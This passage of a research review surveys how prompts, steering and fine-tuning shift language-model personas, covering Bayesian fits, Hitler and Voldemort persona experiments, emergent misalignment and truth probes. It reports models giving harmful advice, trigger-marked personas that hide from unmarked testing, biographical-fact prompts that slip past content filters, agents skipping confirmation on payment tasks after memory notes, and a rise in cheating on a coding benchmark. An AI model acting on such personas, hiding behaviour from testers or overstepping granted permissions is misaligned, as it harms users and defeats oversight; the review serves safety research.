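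A good fit also doesn't prove that the model is doing anything like Bayesian reasoning, because other S-shaped curves can fit the same data. Arora and colleagues compared four equations on small models trained on artificial sequences. When they fitted each equation to all the data, a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation had the lowest error, by a small margin. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian equation did best, with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. This gives some reason to prefer the Bayesian equation for forecasting, at least in models this small.

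### Where the equation stops working

The equation describes average behaviour, and Bigelow and colleagues say that it fits averages better than raw results. A single conversation can differ because of the order of its examples. For an exact Bayesian learner, the order of independent examples would not matter, but language models often change their predictions when someone shuffles them. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse this makes the predictions. On simple sequences of zeros and ones, after 256 examples, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were on average only 0.020 bits worse than the exact Bayesian ones. They conclude that a model can come close to Bayesian prediction without following its rules in every case. A crossover at 16 examples is therefore best read as a typical value, since some users would reach it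 sooner with the same examples in a different order.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation held only for steering strengths between about −3 and +3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and between −1.5 and +1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the answers moved towards a 50/50 split, even with many examples in the prompt. In phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent the persona as a single direction, or that their method of finding the direction, the only one they tried, failed. In the models where steering worked, it usually worked at one layer or a few.

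The equation also has just two options, the persona and its absence, but in a real conversation a model that stops sounding like the assistant could move towards any of several characters. *Stories in Space* (2026) sketches a broader approach, in which a model's state is a set of probabilities over several concepts and a story moves that state along a path. Its concepts are six emotions, such as fear and surprise, so it is still unclear whether the approach works for personas.

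The additive effects of examples and steering could arise even if the two act on different internal representations and combine only near the output. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with different numbers of examples and found that the vector's direction changed sharply as soon as the prompt contained an example. Vectors from prompts with examples also had a weaker effect than a vector of the same length from a prompt without examples. The researchers had not expected these findings and could not explain them. They are a reason to be cautious about assuming that examples simply push the activations along a fixed persona direction.

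### Six harmless facts

Yes/no questions make probabilities easy to measure, but people don't use them to give chatbots a personality. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi and colleagues applied the same equation to open conversation, using the biographical facts about Hitler described at the start of this report. The facts came from an earlier study, which found that fine-tuning a model on them changed its answers on unrelated subjects. Berczi and colleagues wanted to know whether a prompt could produce this effect, which they call weird generalisation, without any training.

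They asked about the model's name, parents and birth, and measured alignment with five open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party of historical figures. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers on each measure for every number of facts. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each identity answer as matching Hitler or not and scored the alignment answers from 0 to 100.

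In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers that matched Hitler followed a sigmoid curve, passing 50% at about six facts and reaching nearly 100% by 15. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at around 90%. The equation can't produce a ceiling below 100%, because its probability approaches 100% as examples accumulate. Perhaps GPT-4.1 answers some questions in its default persona however many facts the prompt contains.

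Alignment fell as identification with Hitler rose, although the facts themselves were harmless. How far it fell depends on the questions and the number of facts:

- On the five open questions, Llama's average score dropped from about 92 to about 53, according to the post's summary, which puts the change of identity at five to ten facts. With 32 facts, Llama scored only 20 to 30.
- On the same five questions, GPT-4.1 dropped only to between 70 and 80.
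- On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's average fell from about 91 to about 74. Many of these questions, especially those on AI and society, gave the persona little to react to.
- On the part of that broader set designed to detect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training, Llama fell from about 91 to about 68.

The post's text doesn't give the number of facts behind the broader set's averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the score at 32 facts.

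Berczi and colleagues explain the spread to unrelated questions as a result of Bayesian reasoning, which favours simpler explanations. Treating each fact as an odd answer from the assistant requires a separate exception for every fact. A single well-known person accounts for all of them, so the evidence soon favours that person, along with that person's opinions on subjects not covered by the facts.

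If this is right, the change in alignment should depend on whose life the facts describe. In a later and larger study, Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models. Models identified as the persona more than half the time after 3 to 10 facts. They fully adopted the harmless personas with almost no misaligned answers, but with the harmful personas they expressed the character's typical views on unrelated questions in up to 80% of cases. So the misalignment came from the particular character, not from a general weakening of safety training whenever a model leaves its default persona.

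In the same study, content filters flagged only 3% of the inputs that built up a persona from biographical facts, compared with 24 to 33% of those that asked for it directly. A filter that checks for harmful text has little to detect when each fact is harmless on its own.

### Which characters and models switch

Models differ in how readily they switch personas. Of the three open models that Berczi and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B changed fastest, followed by Qwen3-Next 80B, and GPT-OSS 120B resisted most. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how readily a model switches, although the larger Llama in Bigelow and colleagues' study needed fewer examples than the smaller one.

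Which model is easier to shift can also depend on the character. One set of examples concerned the Terminator, a film robot that is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt set the scene in 1984, Llama gave about 30% evil responses after 32 examples. GPT-4.1, which had been harder than Llama to turn into Hitler, gave about 44% after a single example and levelled off at 70 to 79%. When the prompt set the scene in 1995, both models stayed between about 2% and 8%. The equation's *b* and γ therefore describe a model paired with a particular character, so a developer can't assume that values measured for one persona hold for another.

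Facts about Abraham Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt and George Washington had a weaker effect, with 40 to 60% of responses relating to the presidents after 32 examples. Three other sets taken from the same fine-tuning study, which listed German cities, Israeli dishes and names of birds, had essentially no effect even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a list of dishes is not associated with any one character in the training data, so the model has no persona to switch to.

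A flat curve fits *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, where examples that failed to identify a task added no evidence, however many there were. But the examples may instead provide some evidence, with the persona's prior probability so low that 90 of them are not enough. Only a longer prompt, or steering towards the missing persona, could distinguish these two explanations.

How well known the character is may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model already holds historical figures such as Darwin as roles, and that a prompt mostly retrieves them. If so, the character of an ordinary user or another private individual would presumably be harder to reproduce, since the model has no stored role to retrieve. The model might still copy their manner from the examples, but these experiments did not test that.

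### Tags and counter-examples

Berczi and colleagues also tested whether a persona can stay dormant until something triggers it. They filled a prompt with equal numbers of facts about Hitler and ordinary assistant answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace, and put markers around only the Hitler facts. When the final question had the same markers, the model identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Without them, it stayed closer to the assistant persona. Moving the markers to the assistant's answers reversed the result, which confirms that the markers determined which persona the model adopted.

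The prompt must have led the model to treat marked and unmarked questions as different situations, each with its own odds of producing the persona. If the model kept a single running total of the evidence, equal amounts for and against the persona would largely cancel out, and it would behave the same way with or without the markers. A tester who asked only unmarked questions would see a nearly normal assistant.

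The researchers then reproduced this arrangement in GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning it on marked facts and the model's own ordinary answers. The trained model identified as Hitler in 60% of answers to marked questions. Adding assistant-like examples to the prompt lowered this to 0% when the examples had the markers and raised it to 72% when they did not. Berczi and colleagues conclude that evidence in one situation does not count in the other, and that unmarked examples may even strengthen the contrast. The drop to 0% is convincing, but the rise is weaker evidence because 12 percentage points could well be due to chance if each figure rests on 100 answers, as in the main experiment.

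In models fine-tuned on the facts without any markers, counter-examples restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the data but only 14% after five. Berczi and colleagues interpret this as a change in the prior, which examples can undo after a little training but which more training shifts too far for them to reverse. In the illustration above, getting back to even odds would take 16 counter-examples if training had moved *b* to +4, and 64 if it had moved *b* to +8.

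Training may also have made each counter-example count for less, and two recovery figures are not enough to distinguish this from a change in the prior. Arora and colleagues' experiments with small models point to both effects. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, but more training also changed the probabilities the model gave to examples of each task.

Contrary to the simple equation, the first four to eight counter-examples made the models trained for one or two passes more likely to identify as Hitler, even though each example described an AI. The researchers think that the question-and-answer layout resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content could counteract it. So an example's format can favour one persona while its content favours another. Using a handful of examples to restore a model's default persona may therefore strengthen the unwanted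 one at first.

### Whether the model is only playing a part

When a reader tried to reproduce the Hitler experiment with 15 facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B often commented on the exercise instead of taking part in it. In one answer, it remarked that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. In another, it discussed what views on gender a person from that time and place would probably have held. To the reader, the model seemed to be following an unstated instruction to play a role rather than changing its persona.

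Berczi largely agreed and said the team had seen the same thing. The models infer from the answers which character the user wants, so persona induction through examples is "largely role-play". Berczi maintained that the finding still matters because many models also take on the character's typical behaviour, as they do after fine-tuning. The difference may lie in whether the model shows any awareness of playing a part. The team's early results were mixed. In some answers the model spoke as the character while acknowledging the imitation, in some it described the character in the third person, and in some it showed no sign of awareness.

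The layout of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. The reader put all the facts into one user message, where they look like a document about somebody. Kim and colleagues describe placing them in ordinary conversation turns, where they look like things the model has already said. The difference could matter if, as *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* argues, models tend to act consistently with the behaviour already in their context. But Berczi's team saw role-play in its own experiments too, so the layout can't fully explain the disagreement.

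The equation's log odds could describe either which character is speaking or which character the user wants, and the curve would look the same. The objection is stronger against the claim that fine-tuning and examples act on a single underlying belief. For example, Sturgeon and colleagues found that personas from examples barely changed what the model represented as true. The objection also raises the question of how firmly a persona from examples holds once someone challenges it.

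In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope*, set out to measure this. They gave each persona two scores between 0 and 1. Depth reflects how fully the model claims to be the character, including when a user asks it to step out of the role. Value drift reflects how far its answers move towards harm. They induced Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in GPT-4.1 in four ways:

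| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a trigger | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples refused like a normal assistant, while the other three gave advice. Measuring how often a model claims a name, as in the sigmoid curves for Hitler, can therefore overstate how much of its behaviour has changed. The two scores depend on a judge model and the wording of the questions, but a second judge ranked the four methods in the same order of depth.

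The system prompt result is also evidence against treating role-play as harmless. That prompt told the model to speak as Voldemort and stay in character, and it produced the deepest persona and the most harmful answers. When the researchers cut it down to just a statement that the model was Voldemort, depth stayed high at 0.85 but value drift fell to 0.18. The instruction to answer in character had therefore caused much of the shift toward Voldemort's values.

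Models again differed a great deal. Examples changed Llama 3.3 70B much as they changed GPT-4.1, but they hardly changed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Even with the system prompt, Claude reached a depth of only 0.35, against 0.96 for Llama. It mostly answered the questions about its identity as itself and rarely refused them. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is the likely reason, though they had no version of Claude without that training to compare.

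## How narrow examples can produce harmful behaviour on unrelated questions

In the experiments with Hitler and Voldemort, even harmless examples could shift a model's values because they identified one character. A prompt containing a few bad answers about investing can also change how a model answers questions about loneliness or philosophy, even though those answers don't identify anyone. This is emergent misalignment, which researchers found first in fine-tuning and later in prompts.

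### The discovery in fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. They then asked the model eight neutral, open-ended questions they had selected, and 20% of its answers were misaligned. It expressed admiration for Nazis, suggested that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. On a broader set of 48 questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

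When Betley and colleagues rewrote the training data so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the misalignment disappeared, even though the model's side of each conversation stayed the same. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment. The model's role also mattered. In a later experiment, they fine-tuned a base model on insecure code and got misaligned answers 58% of the time when the chat format presented the model as an assistant, but only 6% when it presented the model as a second user.

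They also tried to produce the effect with examples in a prompt, and could not.

### The same effect without training

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models prompts containing 16 harmful examples from one narrow subject. Between 1% and 24% of the models' answers to harmless, unrelated questions were then misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. Two examples were sometimes enough to produce misaligned answers. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and letting a model reason explicitly before answering did not reliably protect it. The study's October 2025 preprint reported rates of 2% to 17% with 64 examples and up to 58% with 256.

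Prompts of this kind contain ordinary questions with harmful answers, followed by a new question for the model to answer. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with two subjects, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each subject, they drew ten sets of eight examples and tested each set on 64 questions. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

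Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. Some of the test questions touched on money or physical risk, but the rates were almost as high, at 28.6% and 31.4%, on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, physical risk, health or crime. In response to one question about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home.

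Other models reacted very differently. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers about 11% of the time after the financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 less than 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, though Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition for these three. Several open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused to follow the examples or became incoherent. Afonin and colleagues' finding about size therefore doesn't mean that the most capable models are the most vulnerable.

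More examples did not always increase harmful behaviour. With financial examples, Gemini's rate was about 40% for two to eight examples but only 8% for 64, because the model refused more often. The persona equation predicts the opposite. Perhaps a long run of harmful answers makes it easier for a model to detect that something is wrong. However, Liu and colleagues used a single series of examples for this test, so the drop may be due to the particular examples they added.

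### Two explanations

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. When the context contains harmful examples, the model sometimes follows them despite its safety objectives. They tested this explanation by adding instructions to the prompt. Telling models to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and telling them to put the context first raised it. The explanation would also account for the results on model size if larger models are better at picking up patterns in a prompt.

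Another explanation is that being harmful in general is easier to learn than being harmful about one subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue this for fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). An earlier research update from the team, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, describes how they compared the two. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. To get a model that was harmful only about medicine, they had to add a penalty to the training:

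total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × change in behaviour on other subjects

The loss on the medical advice is low when the model gives the training answers a high probability. KL divergence measures the change in behaviour, as how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original chat model, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With a large enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to general questions.

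This narrow solution fitted the medical data less well than the general one, needed larger changes to the weights, and got worse faster when the researchers added noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

Oddly, a generally harmful model fits bad medical advice better than a model that is harmful only on medical questions. In the discussion of the update, one team member suggested that this is because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and training heavily penalises rare, confident mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the narrow model gives the training answer a probability *p* of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten, but misclassifies the tenth and gives it 0.001. A generally harmful model gives 0.6 every time. Training tries to minimise the average of −ln *p*, which is 0.79 for the narrow model and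 0.51 for the general one, even though the narrow model gives the training answer a higher probability on most questions. A reader objected that a language model should easily recognise a medical question, and the team had not yet tested the idea.

None of this applies directly to prompts, where there is no training loss to reduce. But Soligo and colleagues also report that the general solution has more influence on text like that in models' original training data. In the persona equation, a speaker who is reckless about everything may have a higher prior than one who is reckless only about money. A few bad financial answers would then be enough to suggest the generally reckless speaker. Soligo and colleagues did not make this extrapolation from fine-tuning to prompts.

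### Is there a general harmful persona?

The persona explanation requires that the model already represent a harmful character before it sees the examples. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B by running identical answers through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The activations differed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these shared directions from its activations, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

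That is strong evidence that the directions matter in this model, but removing them also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The directions may therefore represent giving bad advice of any kind rather than a character that causes it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, come closer to showing that a character is involved. They found individual features that, when strengthened, produced misalignment in up to 62% of answers, and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

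Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuning produces a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of several hundred test prompts was from the training data, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. On their view, a general evil persona should be harmful everywhere, so harm that fades with distance looks more like ordinary generalisation from the data. They also found that the misalignment direction from a model trained on medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one from a model trained on insecure code, which contradicts Soligo and colleagues' claim that different datasets lead to the same representation.

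Models fine-tuned on different subjects also describe themselves differently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave six such models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which they resembled. The models trained on bad financial, sports or medical advice picked the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always picked the aligned one, although when asked each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions. If emergent misalignment is a persona, it is not the same in every model, and it doesn't always include a misaligned self-description.

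### Observations that would separate the explanations

Afonin and colleagues' test with instructions fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the model adopts a persona. An instruction to put safety first also makes a careful speaker more plausible, and an instruction to follow the examples does the same for a reckless speaker.

The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' main result. When they presented the harmful answers as excerpts from documents to consult, Gemini's rate fell below 1%. The answers also had almost no effect when the prompt labelled them as bad examples or other people's cases. So the model had to treat the harmful text as behaviour to continue, not just read it. But a persona explanation would also predict a drop, because somebody else's bad advice is poor evidence about the assistant's own character.

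A better test is to change who wrote the answers. A model's own earlier replies are evidence about its character, while text returned by a tool, such as a search function, is not. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers in one place or the other, with or without a request to carry on in the same manner. These are the percentages of misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

| Model and subject | Own replies, no request | Own replies, request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, request |
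|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini followed the pattern regardless of who had written it, which favours the context-following explanation. Grok followed it only when it appeared in Grok's own replies. This fits the persona explanation, in which a model treats its own replies as evidence of its character, but Grok may simply have learned to give less weight to instructions that involve tool output. The difference in Grok also narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The low figures without a request are harder to reconcile with the persona explanation, because a record of reckless replies should have been good evidence of a reckless assistant, yet it hardly changed either model until someone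 asked for more such replies.

Comparing harm on near and distant subjects could provide another test. If the examples evoke a generally harmful character, the harm should be about equal on both. Li and colleagues found that harm did not consistently fade with distance when they put eight harmful examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. However, those examples were broadly evil answers, not bad advice on one subject, and the researchers still measured distance from the insecure code. Liu and colleagues found similar rates of harm on related and unrelated questions, which is better evidence that the effect is general, but a model that copies a reckless manner would also produce similar rates.

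Gemini can't be copying financial advice when it answers a question about loneliness, so it must have picked up something more abstract from the examples. That could be a character with its own identity and values, or just a rule about how to answer in this prompt, which is the main difficulty with calling the effect a change of persona. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would explain much of their data. When safe answers of matching length replaced the harmful ones in the examples, the same request to carry on produced no misaligned answers.

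To test whether a model has taken on a harmful character or is only following a pattern in the prompt, researchers could ask it about itself, as Weckauff and colleagues did after fine-tuning. A model with a harmful character might describe itself as harmful even in a new format, while one that was only following a pattern should stop when the pattern ends. Researchers could also remove directions like Nadaf's while the examples are still in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried something similar in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, using a direction that distinguished harmful text the model was meant to continue from harmful text it was meant to consult. Steering against this direction lowered misalignment no more than steering along control directions did. So far, the causal evidence for a harmful persona comes from fine-tuned models and direct steering, and the evidence from prompts fits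 context-following somewhat better.

### How much the measured rates mean

Nearly all these rates depend on a language model that judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single rate changes with the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that two models with the same rate can behave quite differently. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6.

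The judge's errors probably don't explain the main result in prompts, though. Liu and colleagues had people label 320 answers without telling them which prompt had produced each one. These labellers found misalignment in 31% of answers after financial examples and 26% after sports examples, compared with 0% and 1% when the same text appeared as documents. In a further sample chosen to include difficult cases, a human rater confirmed all 14 answers the judge had flagged and found 20 more it had missed.

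A more serious limitation is that few people would fill a prompt with reckless financial advice and then ask about philosophy. Liu and colleagues built a somewhat more realistic test, in which a search system picked documents from a collection that was half harmful. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1% of financial questions and 3% of sports questions when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, and to 19% and 55% when it presented them as behaviour to follow. However, these questions were on the same subject as the documents. On the broader questions, the financial documents had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

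Fine-tuning research also suggests caution about both high and low rates. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that passed standard tests after a supposed fix, then gave harmful answers again when the questions contained cues from the original training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could likewise have resisted Liu and colleagues' prompts and still be vulnerable to others. In Rodríguez Salgado's *History Anchors* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose a harmful next step in 96% of scenarios when told to stay consistent with harmful earlier actions, although this shows harmful behaviour continuing within a scenario, not spreading to new subjects.

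### Harmless sessions with harmful results

The most realistic evidence involves no harmful examples. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry notes from one session to the next. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this. In a new session, the researchers loaded the note and gave the agent a high-stakes simulated task, such as changing payment details, where it should have checked first.

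Without a note, the agents acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, although all the notes came from coding tasks. The notes were part of the cause, since 93% of them gave broader permission than the user had given. But unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60% when the researchers loaded the original transcript instead, which had the right scope.

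Transcripts are more like examples in a prompt than a note is, because a note is closer to an instruction. Neither suggests a harmful character, since the user in these sessions was reasonable and the agent did nothing wrong. An agent that later skips a safety check is therefore more likely to be applying a preference too widely than playing such a character.

A model that resists harmful examples may still pick up bad behaviour from examples of legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers in Liu and colleagues' small test. But Liang and colleagues had it write notes while it repaired outdated software tests, a task where changing the test was the right thing to do. With those notes loaded, its rate of cheating on a separate coding benchmark rose from 29% to 74%.

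## Whether a persona changes what the model represents as true

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may generate the claim that light travels through the aether, an invisible medium that physicists have since abandoned. In its default persona, its answer is that no such medium exists. The persona may change only the model's words, while the model still represents the claim as false. Or it may change what the model represents as true, in which case the false claim could also affect the model's reasoning about other things.

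*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a similar ambiguity in fiction. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may have made the mistake. The line of dialogue is the same either way, so a reader needs other evidence. For a language model, that evidence can come from its activations and from how it responds when someone challenges the claim.

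### Playing a character and realising one

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed thinking of chatbots as role-players. This lets people use everyday psychological terms, such as deception, to describe chatbots without attributing human characteristics to models that lack them. On this view, a model speaking as Darwin doesn't believe in the aether any more than an actor playing him would. Beckmann and Butlin point out that this can seem to leave no individual, only a model that is unlike a person and characters that exist briefly during role-play.

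Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in its original training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, later training leaves a range of possible Assistants with different probabilities, and the conversation narrows the range further. On this view, the default persona is also a character, so comparing Darwin with it means comparing two roles rather than a role and the model's own voice.

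Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains, and one of their experiments suggests that character training can make the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose the model's task, and had the model finish the user's sentence. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

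The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the systems people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether a model's beliefs are genuine. He attributes these states to the conversation thread, not to the model or the hardware. He looks for coherence and persistence, which distinguish realising a persona from playing it. A model that only plays Darwin produces Darwin's sentences, while one that realises Darwin has quasi-beliefs that fit together and persist when challenged. *Fictionalism about Personas* objects that nobody has explained how training would give a model a character's mental states.

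### An experiment with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for such a difference in Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B. For each of their 15 historical characters, they had Claude write 120 "period beliefs", which are false statements that the character would have believed, such as the one about the aether. Another 120 false statements covered similar topics, but the character would have rejected them. Both sets are false, so a persona that affects them differently must be doing more than making the model less accurate overall.

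The researchers induced each character with a system prompt, with up to 32 biographical question-and-answer pairs, or by fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. They also used character training, which starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains the model to prefer answers in character to its ordinary ones, and finally to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

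A linear probe read the activations at the end of each statement and gave a raw score *s*. The researchers put the results on a common scale:

truth score = (*s* − μ_false) / (μ_true − μ_false)

Here μ_false and μ_true are the probe's average scores for statements known to be false and true. A typical false statement therefore scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. The lift is how far fine-tuning raises the score of false statements.

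There were also two tests of behaviour. In the challenge test, the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply, and the user answered, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Another model judged whether the answers stood by the claim or relied on it. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Lift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
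|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the models identified as the character 98% of the time, but their representation of the period's beliefs moved only a twentieth of the way from false to true. When challenged on one of these beliefs, they often gave it up while still speaking in character. The prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, but modesty can't explain why the fine-tuned models gave up false claims so easily, because they defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time. They almost never defended falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

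Character training had a deeper effect. The model defended most of its period beliefs and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. In Qwen, the increases followed the same order but were smaller, at +0.04, +0.09 and +0.15.

The lifts in the table aren't strictly comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment is the average for the two kinds of statement that moved most, those that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Across all 13 kinds of statement, the average lift in Llama is only about 0.11. The figure for character training comes from an earlier layer, with the movement of falsehoods the character would have rejected subtracted. At the layer used for emergent misalignment, the character training figure is +0.20.

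A check that used the original model's probe and scale gives better evidence for the difference. In that check, the two kinds of statement about atrocities rose by about 0.5 under emergent misalignment, while character training produced a gap of only 0.04. But that gap rose to 0.39 when the researchers kept the probe's direction and reset its scale for the trained model. Emergent misalignment clearly moved statements about atrocities, but the size of character training's effect depends heavily on how it is measured.

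A Llama model trained on bad medical advice defended 46% of its false claims, while one trained to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace defended 3%. Each was trained on 7,049 examples, so longer training doesn't explain this difference between emergent misalignment and ordinary persona fine-tuning.

### What examples in the prompt change

Biographical examples gave weaker personas than a system prompt or fine-tuning. After 32 examples, Llama identified as the most famous characters in 80–100% of answers, but never as some of the obscure ones. A judge scored its open-ended answers 30 out of 100 for expressing the character's worldview, compared with 59 with a system prompt and 87 after fine-tuning. The model also defended beliefs from the character's era less often than it did after fine-tuning, when the rate was 14%.

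Examples did have one selective effect, which Sturgeon and colleagues call protection:

protection = change in score for period beliefs − change in score for rejected falsehoods

At layer 30 of Llama, 32 examples lowered the probe's raw score for every kind of statement. The score fell by 0.50 for period beliefs, the falsehoods Darwin would have believed, and by 1.38 for rejected falsehoods. The difference between these drops, 0.88, is the "protection". The score for true statements from the era fell even more, by 1.84. Protection therefore means that the score fell less for period beliefs than for rejected falsehoods, not that the model came to represent period beliefs as true.

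The layer-30 figures are weaker evidence about truth than even this suggests, because the probe was trained on plain text and could not distinguish true from false statements in chat format at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, where it could, protection was +0.46 and still positive for all 15 characters. These included characters whose identity the model never adopted, so protection can occur without a persona. A system prompt produced more protection (+0.86) than character training did (+0.56), although character training affected behaviour much more.

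Control prompts suggest that much of the effect in Llama comes from the general subject matter. At layer 30, neutral encyclopaedia-style facts gave a protection of about 0.33. Facts about the other 14 characters gave 0.67, three quarters of the effect of the right character's facts. Facts about several people from the past may be enough to make old ideas score relatively well. But in Qwen, only the right character's facts gave positive protection, so the character's identity may matter more in some models.

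### What a truth probe measures

Sturgeon and colleagues' scores partly support their warning that the probe may track plausibility instead of truth. Llama's period beliefs scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38. A probe that measured only truth should have scored them near zero. Claims that educated people once believed are more plausible than the simple falsehoods used to train the probe, such as a city placed in the wrong country.

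The fine-tuned models were more likely to defend claims that the probe scored higher. They defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above. Plausible claims might both score higher and be easier to defend, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only how much training had changed each claim's score. The relationship weakened slightly but remained.

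Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any training. They replayed conversations in Google's Gemma 3 27B, asked it yes/no questions, and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers:

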